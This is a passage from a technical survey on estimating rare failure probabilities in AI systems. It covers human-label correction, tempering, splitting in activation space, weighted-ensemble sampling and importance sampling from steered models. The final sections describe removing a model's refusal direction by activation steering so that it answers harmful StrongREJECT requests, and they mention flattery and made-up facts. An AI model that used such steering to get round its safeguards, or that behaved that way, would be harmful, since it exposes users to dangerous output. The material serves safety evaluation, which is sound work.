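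### Correcting the rate with human labels

Epidemiologists have a standard formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the terms used here it is

p = (p_flag − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

The formula works well for common conditions but badly for rare failures. In the example, the numerator is 1.009 × 10⁻⁴ − 1.000 × 10⁻⁴, so a 1% error in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate of p by more than 100%. To estimate p to within 10%, the evaluator would need to know the false-alarm rate to within 0.09% of its value. Measuring it that precisely would take about 12 billion outputs already known to be harmless.

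It is much cheaper to have people label a random sample of the flagged outputs. Let v be the fraction that they judge to be real failures. The failure probability is then

p = p_flag × v / (detection rate).

Estimating v from n independent labels gives a relative variance of (1 − v)/(vn). With v = 0.0089, a relative standard error of 10% requires about 11,100 labels, of which about 99 would be real failures. Labeling would take about 185 hours at one minute per label. If the estimate of p_flag also has a 10% error, the combined error is about 14%, not including uncertainty in the detection rate.

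If the labellers wrongly call 1% of the false alarms harmful, v rises from 0.9% to 1.9% and the estimated failure probability roughly doubles. Rereading every output labelled harmful more carefully would correct most of this error, and only about 210 of the 11,100 outputs would need it.

A stronger model can act as a judge and replace some of the human labels. The judge labels all the flagged outputs, people label a random subset, and the evaluator computes

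v = (judge's average over all flagged outputs) + (average of human label minus judge's label over the subset).

The second term corrects for the judge's mistakes, so the estimate remains unbiased relative to the human labels however poor the judge is. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. If the judge and the human labellers disagree on 0.2% of flagged outputs, and the judge labels around 100,000 of them, about 2,500 human labels are enough for an error close to 10%. A judge that disagreed with people on 1% of flagged outputs would not reduce the number of human labels needed, because the differences between its labels and theirs would vary more than the human labels.

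Raising the classifier's threshold also reduces the number of labels needed. If a higher threshold cut the false-alarm rate to 10⁻⁵ and the detection rate to 70%, reaching an error of 10% would take only about 1,400 labels. But the classifier would then miss 30% of the failures instead of 10%.

### Looking for failures below the threshold

Labels on flagged outputs give no information about the failures the classifier missed. The formula above accounts for missed failures through the detection rate, which is usually measured on a test set of known failures. The test failures may be easier to detect than the ones the model produces in use, so the evaluator also needs labels on outputs below the threshold.

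Only about one in 10 million unflagged outputs in the example is a missed failure, so labelling unflagged outputs at random would almost never find one. But if the classifier is any good, many of the missed failures score just below the threshold. The earlier steps of the temperature schedule produce many outputs with such scores.

The evaluator can correct for how often the schedule produced each output by using the MBAR weights from the section on bridge sampling. Sample n has weight W_n, the share of the base distribution that it represents, and the weights add up to 1. Let y_n be 1 if a person judges sample n to be a failure and 0 otherwise, and let π_n be the probability that the evaluator selects it for labelling. The estimate is

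p̂ = Σ W_n y_n / π_n,

where the sum runs over the labelled samples. This works for any selection rule that gives every sample a known, positive chance of selection. The evaluator can therefore label more outputs from the score ranges where failures are likely, without biasing the result.

The next table shows how quickly the number of labels needed grows as the evaluator includes lower score ranges. It divides the base distribution into four ranges of the classifier's score, with an assumed number of failures in each. The last column gives the labels needed for a standard error of 10⁻⁷, which is 10% of the true failure probability, if the evaluator labels that range and every range above it. These figures assume independent samples and the best possible split of labels between ranges.

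| Score range | Share of all outputs | Failure probability in this range | Failures covered so far | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 90% | 9,000 |
| Just below the threshold | 10⁻³ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 98% | 34,000 |
| Further below | 10⁻² | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 99.5% | 94,000 |
| Everything else | 0.989 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 100% | 1,020,000 |

Also labelling outputs just below the threshold nearly quadruples the work but finds most of the missed failures. The lowest score range needs far more labels than its low scores suggest, because each failure found there would represent a large share of all outputs. A small check of this range can't rule out a serious problem. If people labelled 3,000 of its outputs and found no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the failure probability in the example. The estimate therefore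 depends on the assumption that the classifier gives real failures high scores, rather than scores below the lowest range that people have labelled thoroughly.

### False alarms and poorly mixed chains

With ideal sampling, the tempered distribution contains every kind of flagged output in its natural proportion. Many inputs can completely fool a neural network, but most are very improbable under the base distribution, so they make up little of the sample. The cap on the shortfall also helps, because a text that the classifier rates as extremely harmful gets no more weight than one just above the threshold.

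Poorly mixed chains can fail to preserve these proportions. They tend to gather wherever the classifier's score is easiest to raise, which may be among strange but harmless texts. Suppose that repetitive nonsense contains no real failures and makes up 10% of flagged outputs, but 90% of the chains' flagged samples. Human labellers would then find real failures in 0.1% of the chains' flagged samples, instead of the correct 0.9%. The corrected failure probability would be nine times too low even if the estimate of p_flag were exact.

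More labels would only measure the wrong fraction more precisely. Plain sampling can reveal the poor mixing, because false alarms make flagged outputs fairly common. A million plain runs produce about 100 flagged outputs, of which about ten would be nonsense, compared with 90% in the tempered sample. Readers would only have to sort the outputs by type to see the difference. The same million runs would contain only about one real failure, which is too few to check the failure probability directly.

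### Many separate most-likely failures

The shape of the flagged region affects how easily a sampler can cover it. A neural network's flagged region can have many of the dominating points mentioned earlier, which are separate places where failures are locally most probable.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* uses a one-dimensional case to show how large the error can be when a proposal misses one of these points. Suppose x follows a standard normal distribution and counts as a failure if it is above 4 or below −3. The true failure probability is 1.38 × 10⁻³, almost all of it from values below −3. A proposal centred at 4 produces a value below −3 only about once in 10¹² draws. Almost every run therefore returns 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, the probability of exceeding 4, which is about 44 times too low.

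To avoid such omissions, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, search for every dominating point before sampling. They assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution, or a mixture of normal distributions. If the inputs are independent standard normal numbers, the most probable failure is the one closest to the origin, and the search works as follows:

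1. Find the flagged case a that is closest to the origin.
2. Set aside every case x with a·(x − a) ≥ 0. These are the cases beyond a flat wall through a, at right angles to the line from the origin.
3. Find the closest flagged case among the rest, and repeat until no flagged cases remain.

In the two-corner problem, the search could find (3, 3) first. The wall is then the line x₁ + x₂ = 6, and the whole right-hand corner lies beyond it. The next search finds (−3, 3), which accounts for the rest of the failures. The importance sampling proposal is an equal mixture of normal distributions centred at these two points.

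Finding the closest flagged case is hard for a neural network because its output is not a simple function of its input. Bai and colleagues use networks built from rectified linear units, which output y = max(x, 0) for an input x. Such a network is linear once we know which units are on. They give each unit a variable z that is either 0 or 1, together with the constraints

y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ x − l(1 − z), y ≤ uz,

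where l and u are lower and upper limits on x. With z = 1 the constraints force y = x, and with z = 0 they force y = 0. Integer programming software can then search over the on/off settings and find the closest flagged case exactly. A similar set of constraints describes a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

In a two-dimensional test with one dominating point, this took less than half a second for networks with 150 to 200 units. As Bai and colleagues reduced the variance of the inputs to make failures rarer, the relative error per draw rose from about 2.5 to 10. With draws spread uniformly over the input range, it rose from 5 to 55. At the rarest failures tested, uniform sampling would therefore need about 30 times as many draws for the same accuracy.

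A second test had two separate failure regions, with dominating points at about (0.11, 4.16) and (4.19, 3.59). If each input has variance 1, the density at the second point is about 1/700 of that at the first, so missing the second point would probably change the estimate little. Missing a point matters most when the points are about equally probable, or when the sampler has found only the less probable ones.

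Bai and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish gamma rays from background in telescope data with ten input features. They added random noise to one correctly classified case and estimated how often the prediction would change. The search found 53 dominating points for a forest of ten trees and 217 for a network with just 40 hidden units. Because the search continues until no flagged cases remain, it can show that the sampler covered every region, which the estimates' narrow confidence intervals cannot.

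A tempered sampler has no such guarantee. If 1,000 samples were spread evenly over 217 separate regions, each region would have fewer than five. One round of multinomial resampling would then lose about two regions on average, even with equal weights. This example is pessimistic because several dominating points can lie on the curved edge of one connected region. A chain can explore such a region without crossing any gap. Still, the example is a reason to use far more samples when a neural network defines failure.

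The exact search does not extend to language models, because prompts don't follow a normal distribution and the optimisation problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently. Even when the search succeeds, it makes the estimate of the flagged rate reliable but does not correct the classifier's mistakes. Bai and colleagues point out that a failure set learned from data gives only an approximate value for the true failure probability.

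### An upper bound from a one-sided classifier

Some classifier errors are less dangerous than others. The difference between the flagged rate and the failure probability is

p_flag − p = (probability of a false alarm) − (probability of a missed failure).

If the classifier misses no failures, the flagged rate is an upper bound on p. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* describes Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE), a two-stage method that builds such a classifier and then estimates its flagged rate.

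In the first stage, the evaluator runs the real system on a set of cases and records which ones fail. The cases can come from a uniform distribution over a large box or from an existing method such as splitting. The evaluator then trains a neural network to predict failure and lowers the network's threshold until it misses none of the recorded failures.

To confirm that no failure remains unflagged, the method relies on the earlier assumption that increasing an input never makes a failing case safe. Under this assumption, if a case is safe, every case with equal or lower values of all the inputs is also safe, so the safe cases from the first stage mark out a region that contains no failures. The evaluator chooses the highest threshold at which every unflagged case lies inside this region.

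The second stage finds the dominating points of the flagged region with the search described above and estimates the flagged rate by importance sampling. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* proves that, for normally distributed inputs, this estimate is unlikely to fall below p by more than a chosen fraction. The number of draws in the second stage grows only as a power of ln(1/p). The method also gives a lower bound by using a classifier with no false alarms.

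A rough calculation for the toy problem, where failures start at 13.8, shows how loose the upper bound can be. If the highest safe case in the first stage is 13, the classifier must flag everything above 13, so the upper bound is e⁻¹³, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, slightly more than twice the true value. If the highest safe case is 10, the bound is 45 times the true value. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling* likewise describes the classifier's bound as tight if the network can represent the failure region well and conservative otherwise.

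A tight bound is much harder to get with several inputs. With two inputs, about ten safe cases spaced along the edge of the safe region might be enough to trace it. With ten inputs, the same spacing would take about 10⁹ cases. The method's numerical examples include safety tests of driving algorithms, where a person may be able to say which direction of each input is more dangerous.

In the language model example, the flagged rate of 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ also happens to be an upper bound on the true failure rate, because false alarms are 1,000 times more common than missed failures. But the evaluator can't know this without evidence from below the threshold, and the bound is 100 times the true rate.

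### Errors from a surrogate model

Engineers have a similar problem when they replace a slow simulator with a neural network that predicts its output. The simulator corresponds to the human labeller, so they want to run it as few times as possible. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2026) analyses the error this replacement causes in the failure probability.

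Let g(x) be the true score and ĝ(x) the surrogate's prediction. The surrogate can misclassify a case only if its error is at least the distance between the true score and the threshold. So for any distance τ, every misclassified case has either a true score within τ of the threshold or a prediction error larger than τ.

Suppose the proposal produces a case within τ of the threshold with probability at most Cτ^κ, where C and κ are constants. Let e be the surrogate's root-mean-square error under the same proposal. By Markov's inequality, the error exceeds τ with probability at most e²/τ². The misclassification probability is therefore at most

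Cτ^κ + e²/τ².

Choosing τ to minimize this gives a bound proportional to e^(2κ/(κ+2)). If scores are spread fairly evenly around the threshold, κ = 1 and the bound is proportional to e^(2/3). Making the surrogate's error 1,000 times smaller then makes the bound on misclassification 100 times smaller.

Gao and Karniadakis convert the surrogate's misclassification rate into an error in the failure probability by assuming a limit on the importance weights. If no weight exceeds 10⁻⁵ and the surrogate misclassifies 1% of the proposal's draws, the bias is at most 10⁻⁷. There is also sampling error, which shrinks as the number of draws grows, while the bias does not. An error bar calculated from the spread of the weights covers only the sampling error.

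The bound is most likely to fail where the surrogate misclassifies a whole failure region as safe. The proposal then rarely samples that region, so the importance weights there can be enormous, and the assumed limit on them no longer holds. The surrogate could have a small average error on the proposal's draws and still miss most of the failure probability.

Gao and Karniadakis reduce this risk by running the real simulator on cases close to the surrogate's predicted threshold and different from those already used. They compared this greedy selection with random selection from the same proposal. The first problem in the table has two inputs and four separate failure regions. The others have 100 inputs and involve diffusion or heat. Each estimate is an average over 50 repeats.

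| Problem | Reference probability | Greedy selection | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four failure regions | 1.21 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.76 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Diffusion | 1.39 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.09 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Heat with a random source | 5.93 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Heat with random conductivity | 7.63 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.57 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ |

Random selection underestimated the failure probability on all four problems, by between 22% and 63%. On the diffusion problem, an older method based on a Gaussian process did worse, with an estimate of zero. The method stops running the simulator once the predicted score of every candidate is at least two standard deviations from the threshold. Its first surrogate already met this condition, but predicted no failures.

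The surrogate saves fewer simulator runs than the reported figures suggest. For the two heat problems, Gao and Karniadakis report about 220 runs per estimate, compared with 4,200 for the same importance sampler without a surrogate. The 220 includes only a fiftieth of the 512 runs that trained the first surrogate, because all 50 repeats share it. A single estimate would take about 720 runs, so the saving is about sixfold instead of nineteenfold. The spread across repeats also leaves out the variation that training a new first surrogate each time would add.

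Greedy selection could also help choose which outputs people label to improve a classifier. But the fraction of failures among those outputs isn't a valid estimate of v, because the evaluator picked them for being close to the threshold. Measuring v still requires a separate random sample, or one with known selection probabilities.

### The total cost with labels included

The earlier comparisons were based on the number of model runs. Using a classifier adds a classifier call to each run, and the correction needs human labels. The table gives the cost of estimating the failure probability in the running example with an error of about 10%, assuming a model run costs 0.1 cents, a classifier call 0.01 cents and a label 1 dollar.

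| Method | Model runs | Human labels | Total cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, labelling every output | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Plain sampling, labelling flagged outputs | 110 million | 11,100 | 132,000 |
| Tempering with 10 moves per step | 1.4 million | 11,100 | 12,600 |
| Tempering with 1,000 moves per step | 133 million | 11,100 | 158,000 |

The last three rows measure only failures that the classifier detects. The tempering rows assume four steps and a final sample with a third of its outputs flagged, so getting 11,100 flagged outputs takes about 33,000 samples.

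The classifier saves the most because people no longer have to read every output. If the chains mix quickly, tempering cuts the cost by another factor of ten, and labels then make up almost 90% of the total. With 1,000 moves per step, tempering costs more than plain sampling. Tempering helps less here than it would for a one-in-a-million event, because false alarms make the flagged event 100 times more common. Continuing the chains at the last β, instead of taking every sample through the whole schedule, could cut the number of runs to about a quarter and make tempering cheaper than plain sampling again.

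Using gradients would triple the compute for each move if a gradient takes as much compute as two calls to both the model and the classifier, since the move also needs one call to each to compute a score. At ten moves per step, the sampling cost would rise from about $1,500 to $4,500, still less than half the cost of the labels. The extra cost would be worthwhile if gradients reduced the number of moves from 1,000 to ten. But when the classifier reads a model's written output, the gradient can't pass directly back to the prompt, because the model's choice of each token is discrete.

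## Tempering and splitting applied to language models

Most of the experiments described so far used simulators or image classifiers, whose inputs are continuous. Text is discrete, and the changes a sampler can easily propose depend on which text the model tends to generate. Research from 2026 has tested biased Markov chains on complete texts, splitting on a model's activations, and splitting on unfinished texts.

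### The TinyStories experiment

Dorman and colleagues wanted to know how often a model trained on stories for young children writes text very hard to read, and how often its text has an unusually high or low probability. They gave TinyStories-8M the 16-token opening about the rhinoceros as a prompt and had it write 100-token completions.

Their readability score is

4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43.

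A score of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five or six, and 14 to a university student. At ten words per sentence, a text scores 2.4 if its words average four characters and 14 if they average about 6.5. The other score in the experiment is the logarithm of the completion's probability.

The sampler weighted each completion by e^(λb), where b is the score and λ the strength of the bias. Ten values of λ favoured high scores and ten favoured low ones. In each direction, ten chains went through the ten values from weakest to strongest, with 40,000 steps at each. This produced 8 million completions. A step rewrote about half a completion on average, so the chains generated about 400 million tokens for each score.

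The researchers added 200,000 plain draws and combined all the samples with MBAR. For comparison, they drew about 4.2 million completions by plain sampling, which also totaled about 420 million tokens.

Of the 8 million completions from the readability chains, about 7 million contributed to the final estimate. Burn-in removed 800,000 of the others, so at most two or three of the 20 bias values can have failed the Gelman–Rubin check.

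Plain sampling left many score ranges in the tails empty, but the biased chains filled them. Dorman and colleagues report probability densities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could measure. The chains also reached readability scores well outside the range found in the training stories, which plain sampling did not.

The estimates furthest into the tails are uncertain. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of them by nearly their full size, so the shorter chains must have given either almost zero or almost twice the final value. Yang and colleagues point out that no independent reference values exist for these tails, so nobody can say how accurate the estimates are.

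Among ordinary completions, those that are harder to read tend to be slightly less probable. But many of the most extreme completions in the chains, including the repetitive stories described earlier, had a high probability. Dorman and colleagues suggest filtering out such text by counting consecutive repeated tokens. This can be done while the model is still generating text, whereas the readability formula needs complete sentences.

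They argue that the method is feasible for large models too. At the rate they cite for Google's Gemini, about 10¹⁵ tokens a month, 400 million tokens is roughly one second of worldwide processing. That covers only one prompt and one score. A thousand prompts would take about 17 minutes of Google's entire capacity.

Anyone repeating the experiment has to choose the strongest bias. As a rule of thumb, Dorman and colleagues suggest values of λ up to about 10^(−m) when the most extreme scores are around 10^m. Taken literally, this rule gives a bias too weak to reach far into a tail. For readability scores between 0 and 15, it gives a λ of about 0.1. The weights of any two completions then differ by at most a factor of e^1.5, so no kind of completion can become more than 4.5 times as common. For a one-in-a-million completion to make up a third of the samples, λ would have to be at least 0.85.

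### A test on events of known probability

Yang and colleagues tested this sampler on events whose probabilities they had measured independently. They gave GPT-2 Small the prompt "Once upon a time" and asked how often a chosen token appears in the next ten. They steered the chains with the target token's average log-probability, the score described earlier.

Ten chains each ran 1,219 steps at every bias value from 0.1 up to 1.0, in increments of 0.1. With 6,090 plain draws and the ten starting texts, this makes 128,000 texts per estimate. The table shows the results for five tokens and the number of hits expected from 128,000 plain draws.

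| Token | Reference probability | Expected hits with plain sampling | Share of the sampler's texts with the token | Sampler's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 79 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| atten | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| iminary | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| sembly | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |

The sampler's estimate was accurate for the most common token and about 35% too low for the next. It never produced any of the three tokens with probabilities below 10⁻⁵. Yang and colleagues' competing method, iterative unalignment, estimated all five probabilities to within a factor of 1.6. By their accounting, it also took less computing time, 214 seconds compared with 294.

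They attribute the zeros to the chain rewriting only the end of a text at each step, which makes it hard to find rare outputs that are isolated from ordinary ones. Weak steering also seems to have contributed, since the sampler made "mere" only 1.7 times as common as in ordinary output, and "atten" about six times as common. The figure for "atten" comes from about eight hits, some of which may be the same text counted again after a rejected move.

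If the sampler had also made the other three tokens six times as common, we would expect about 1.3 hits for "iminary", 0.09 for "sembly" and 0.01 for "soDeliveryDate". Zero hits would then be unsurprising for "iminary" and very likely for the other two.

The steering was weak because the score averages over ten positions. Suppose a change to the text makes the target token 10,000 times more likely at one position and leaves the other nine unchanged. The average log-probability rises by 9.2/10, or 0.92. Even at the strongest bias, this multiplies the text's weight by only e^0.92, or 2.5. The chain therefore has only a weak tendency to keep such a text, even though the text is far more likely to produce the token.

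An adaptive schedule would have kept increasing the bias, because its stopping rule requires failures to make up a set share of the samples. Yang and colleagues used the same untuned schedule for every token. Their own method also had the same settings throughout, but it adjusts its regularisation strength during training. The chains ran for only 1,219 steps at each bias, compared with 40,000 in the TinyStories experiment, although ten-token texts should be easier to explore than 100-token ones.

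A stronger bias would probably help with some tokens, such as "sembly". It is the end of "assembly", so it becomes far more likely once the model has written "as", and a chain that kept such openings could reach it in two stages. But "SoDeliveryDate" looks like a fragment of computer code, and few story openings are likely to lead to it. If the model gave a token the same tiny probability after every opening, new endings written by the original model would contain it no more often than plain samples do, whatever the bias.

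The test shows that this combination of score and schedule fails for rare tokens, and that the Gelman–Rubin statistic does not detect the failure. Chains under a weak bias pass the check because they all stay close to ordinary text and so resemble each other. Neither this test nor the TinyStories experiment used a stronger or adaptive schedule, so how well one would work is unknown.

### Splitting in activation space

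Parulekar and Liu avoid the problem of proposing rare tokens by working with the model's activations. The prompt is random, and the model always chooses its most probable next token. They estimate the probability that this token is a particular target, for targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

Before choosing a token, the model condenses the whole prompt into one list of numbers, its final activation a. It normalises this list and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The model chooses the target if its logit is higher than all the others. Whether a prompt causes the failure therefore depends only on a, and the gap between the target's logit and the highest competing logit gives a graded score.

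The procedure is the hard-level splitting described earlier, applied to activations:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts, record the final activations and fit a smooth distribution to them.
2. Start with a population of activations.
3. Set the next score level from the current population. Discard the activations below it, copy the rest, and record the fraction that reached the level.
4. Move each activation with Langevin steps, rejecting any step that falls below the level.
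5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the level is high enough for the target to win, then multiply the recorded fractions.

Sampling over activations works where a search over prompts often fails. Parulekar and Liu report that importance sampling over prompts often finds no input that produces the rarest targets, so it returns an estimate of zero. An activation can move toward the target in small steps even when no single-word change to the prompt would bring it closer.

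However, the estimate depends on the fitted distribution far outside the range of the recorded activations. Suppose the failure occurs when one normally distributed quantity exceeds a threshold, and the fitted distribution's standard deviation is 5% too small. The estimate will be about 2.8 times too low for a true probability of 10⁻⁵, and about seven times too low for 10⁻⁹. Longer chains or more samples would not correct this error, and repeated runs with the same fitted distribution would give similar estimates. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe the method as unbiased except for the error caused by the mismatch between the fitted and true distributions.

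Its strongest competitor was quadratic logit decomposition, an earlier method by Wu and Hilton. It splits each recorded activation into a part that points toward the target and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. A thousand activations yield a million combinations, so the method can detect rarer events. It first transforms the activations so that the two parts are uncorrelated, but it requires full independence.

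For example, suppose that 1% of activations are outliers in which both parts are ten times their usual size, and that the model outputs the target only when a large first part is combined with an ordinary remainder. No real activation meets this condition, but about 1% of the combinations do, so the competitor would overestimate the target's probability. Parulekar and Liu found that it did tend to overestimate rare events.

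When the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better than its competitor on the one-layer and four-layer models, and the two nearly tied on the two-layer model. The competitor could do better when the loss penalized underestimates more heavily, and its errors varied less from token to token. For a safety case, an estimate that is reliably somewhat too high may be more useful than one that is right on average but sometimes far too low.

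These results apply to the first token after a random prompt in very small models. A harmful reply is usually many tokens long, and each token the model writes changes the activations that follow. An evaluator would need a way to carry the sampled activations forward through the reply.

### Copying promising beginnings

Splitting can also follow a text as the model writes it. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapt a method that physicists introduced in 1996. It keeps N unfinished texts, each with a weight, and pauses at a series of checkpoints to copy some and drop others:

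1. Start N texts from the same prompt, each with weight 1/N.
2. Have the original model continue every text to the next checkpoint. The weights stay the same.
3. Sort the texts into bins, so that those in the same bin seem about equally likely to end in failure.
4. Choose how many texts each bin should have. Draw that many from the bin with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and divide the bin's total weight equally among them.
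5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the last checkpoint. Then finish the texts and add up the weights of those that fail.

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues give every occupied bin about the same number of texts. A bin with a small part of the total weight can therefore get as many continuations as a bin with almost all of it.

For the agent that fails only by taking three wrong steps in a row, each with probability 1/100, the method can start with 1,000 runs and a checkpoint after each of the first two steps. After step one, about ten runs have gone wrong, with a total weight of 0.01. The method expands them to 500 copies with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁵ each, and reduces the other 990 runs to 500. After step two, about five of the 500 copies have gone wrong again, with a total weight of 10⁻⁴. The method expands these to 500 copies with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁷ each. About five of those fail at step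 three, and their weights add up to 10⁻⁶, the true probability.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins and any number of copies, provided every occupied bin keeps at least one text. A poor choice only makes the estimate less precise. They also derive its variance for large N. Write h for the probability that an unfinished text will end in failure, the ideal score from the section on failure scores. The variance is approximately

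(1/N) × [Σ (π²/α) U + Σ (π²/α) V],

where both sums run over checkpoints and bins, and the first also includes the starting point. For each bin, π is its probability under the base distribution and α is its share of the N texts. U is the average variance in h that the next stretch of writing adds, and V is the variance in h among texts in the same bin.

In the three-step example, all the texts in a bin have the same h, so V is zero. The starting point contributes 99/N to the relative variance and each of the two checkpoints contributes 198/N, for a total of 495/N. An error of 10% therefore takes about 49,500 runs, compared with 10⁸ for plain sampling. The method needs no burn-in or repeated moves, so the total computation is close to that of generating 49,500 complete outputs.

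The formula also bounds how much variance badly chosen bins can add. If M bins each get an equal share of the texts, α is 1/M and π is at most 1, so the first sum is at most M times the variance of plain sampling. The second sum adds to this when texts in the same bin have very different chances of leading to failure. If there are no early signs of failure, the method is somewhat worse than plain sampling and will usually give an estimate of zero when N is far below 1/p.

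Good bins require a way to judge an unfinished text, such as a score for the text so far or the model's internal activations. Researchers had already found that these activations can predict whether a response will be safe, even after a few tokens. Liu and colleagues tried both kinds of signal without additional training. They report that, with both small and large models, the method was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling on several safety tasks, including one in which the failure was a toxic story.

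The finished texts and their weights represent the whole base distribution, so the evaluator can rescore them under a different definition of failure, such as a stricter classifier, and still get an unbiased estimate. The estimate will be imprecise if the newly defined failures come mostly from beginnings that the method rarely copied.

In a related test, Yang and colleagues got a much less encouraging result with a form of twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which also copies promising beginnings while generating text with the original model. They scored each beginning by generating 20 two-token continuations and averaging the target token's log-probability along them. On ten tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, the method's average efficiency was 0.87 times that of plain sampling. The copying had concentrated the population on a few high-scoring beginnings.

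The weighted ensemble is partly protected against this because it draws separately within each bin, so low-scoring bins keep their share of texts. But both methods depend on some beginnings being more likely than others to lead to the failure. Toxicity may build up over several sentences, so a checkpoint can detect it as it develops, but a rare token may become likely only one position before it appears, leaving almost no time to copy the text.

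### What each method needs

The methods require different levels of access to the model, which may decide the choice for an outside evaluator.

| Method | What the evaluator needs from the model | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Biased chains, Dorman and colleagues | Completions that continue a partial reply | A graded score for finished text |
| Biased chains in the token test, Yang and colleagues | The same, plus the target token's probability at every position | A target token |
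| Activation splitting, Parulekar and Liu | Final activations and the weights that turn them into logits | A distribution fitted to real activations |
| Weighted ensemble, Liu and colleagues | Completions that continue a partial reply, plus activations if they define the bins | A way to judge unfinished text |

None of these methods needs gradients through the full model; activation splitting uses only the gradient of the fitted distribution. Importance sampling over prompts needs both gradients through the full model and the exact probability of every prompt.

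Some scores require additional access to the model. Dorman and colleagues could have measured readability through a public interface, because it depends only on the text, but their log-probability score requires token probabilities. Neither the biased chains nor the weighted ensemble can be run through an interface that accepts only complete user messages and always starts a new reply.

Activation splitting also differs from the other methods in its source of randomness. It averages over prompts and measures the outcome at one token, while the others fix a prompt and average over what the model writes. To estimate the failure rate across ordinary use, an evaluator would have to repeat the biased chains or the weighted ensemble for many prompts.

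## Alternatives that learn a proposal or extrapolate

Tempering needs a chain that can reach the failures in small steps, and such a chain may not exist for text. An evaluator who has the model's weights can instead alter the model so that it fails often, sample from the altered model, and use importance weights to estimate the original failure rate. These samples are independent, so the evaluator doesn't need to check burn-in or mixing. The evaluator can also avoid sampling rare failures by measuring failure rates where failures are common and extrapolating the trend.

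### Steering a model toward failure

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often safety-trained models give a harmful reply to a fixed prompt. They began with plain sampling on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreaks. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next token, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when 10,000 replies were sampled for each.

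To make harmful replies more common, they use activation steering. They run the model on harmful and harmless requests and subtract one group's average activations from the other's. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction r, which for these requests corresponds to refusing. They then replace each activation a with

a − λ(r·a)r,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the refusal direction to remove.

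The steered model complies far more often than the original, but the usual importance weights correct for this. If q(x) is the steered model's probability of writing reply x, the average weighted failure count is

Σ q(x) × [p₀(x)/q(x)] × I(x) = Σ p₀(x) I(x) = p.

The steered model's probabilities cancel, so the result does not depend on how the evaluator altered the model, as long as the steered model can still produce every failure the original could.

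### Why the weights become unstable in long outputs

Small mismatches compound in long texts because a reply's weight is a product of one ratio per token:

p₀(x)/q(x) = Π p₀(next token | text so far) / q(next token | text so far).

Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, so most ratios are within about 20% of a typical value. After L tokens, the logarithm of the weight has a variance of 0.04L. If this logarithm is roughly normal, the effective sample size is e^(−0.04L) times the number of replies.

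The effective sample size is 14% of the number of replies sampled when replies are 50 tokens long, and 0.03% when they are 200 tokens long. A thousand replies of 200 tokens would contain less information than one equally weighted reply. Half of them would have weights below 1.8% of the average weight, so most estimates would be much too low.

Angell and colleagues limit the problem in two ways. First, they mix the two models' probabilities at every token. If the original model has a share α in the mixture, no token's ratio can exceed 1/α. With equal shares the limit is 2, but the ratios of 20 tokens at that limit still multiply to a weight of about a million.

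They also let the steered model write only the opening and have the original model write the rest, so every ratio after the switch is exactly 1. In the example, switching after 20 tokens would keep the effective sample size at 45% for replies of any length. This suits refusals, which usually show in the first few words, but it would help less with an agent that makes its dangerous choice late in a task.

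Angell and colleagues then search for the best steering strength, mixture share and switching point. They generate trial replies with many settings and reweight the harmful ones to match the original model's distribution. They choose the setting under which those weighted replies have the highest average log-probability. They use a tenth of the requests for this search and apply the chosen setting to all of them.

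### How far the steering results reach

On five models, the weighted estimates matched those from 10,000 plain replies while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For harm probabilities of around 10⁻⁴, 500 samples were enough. In a second test, on leading questions that could prompt flattery or made-up facts, the advantage was also larger for rarer behaviour.

The reference values are imprecise. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 replies contain one failure on average, so the reference has a relative error of 100%. The comparison also leaves out requests with no failures in the reference sample. A request with a true rate of 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is included, its reference value is at least ten times too high. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about rates much below 10⁻⁴, although some reported estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹².

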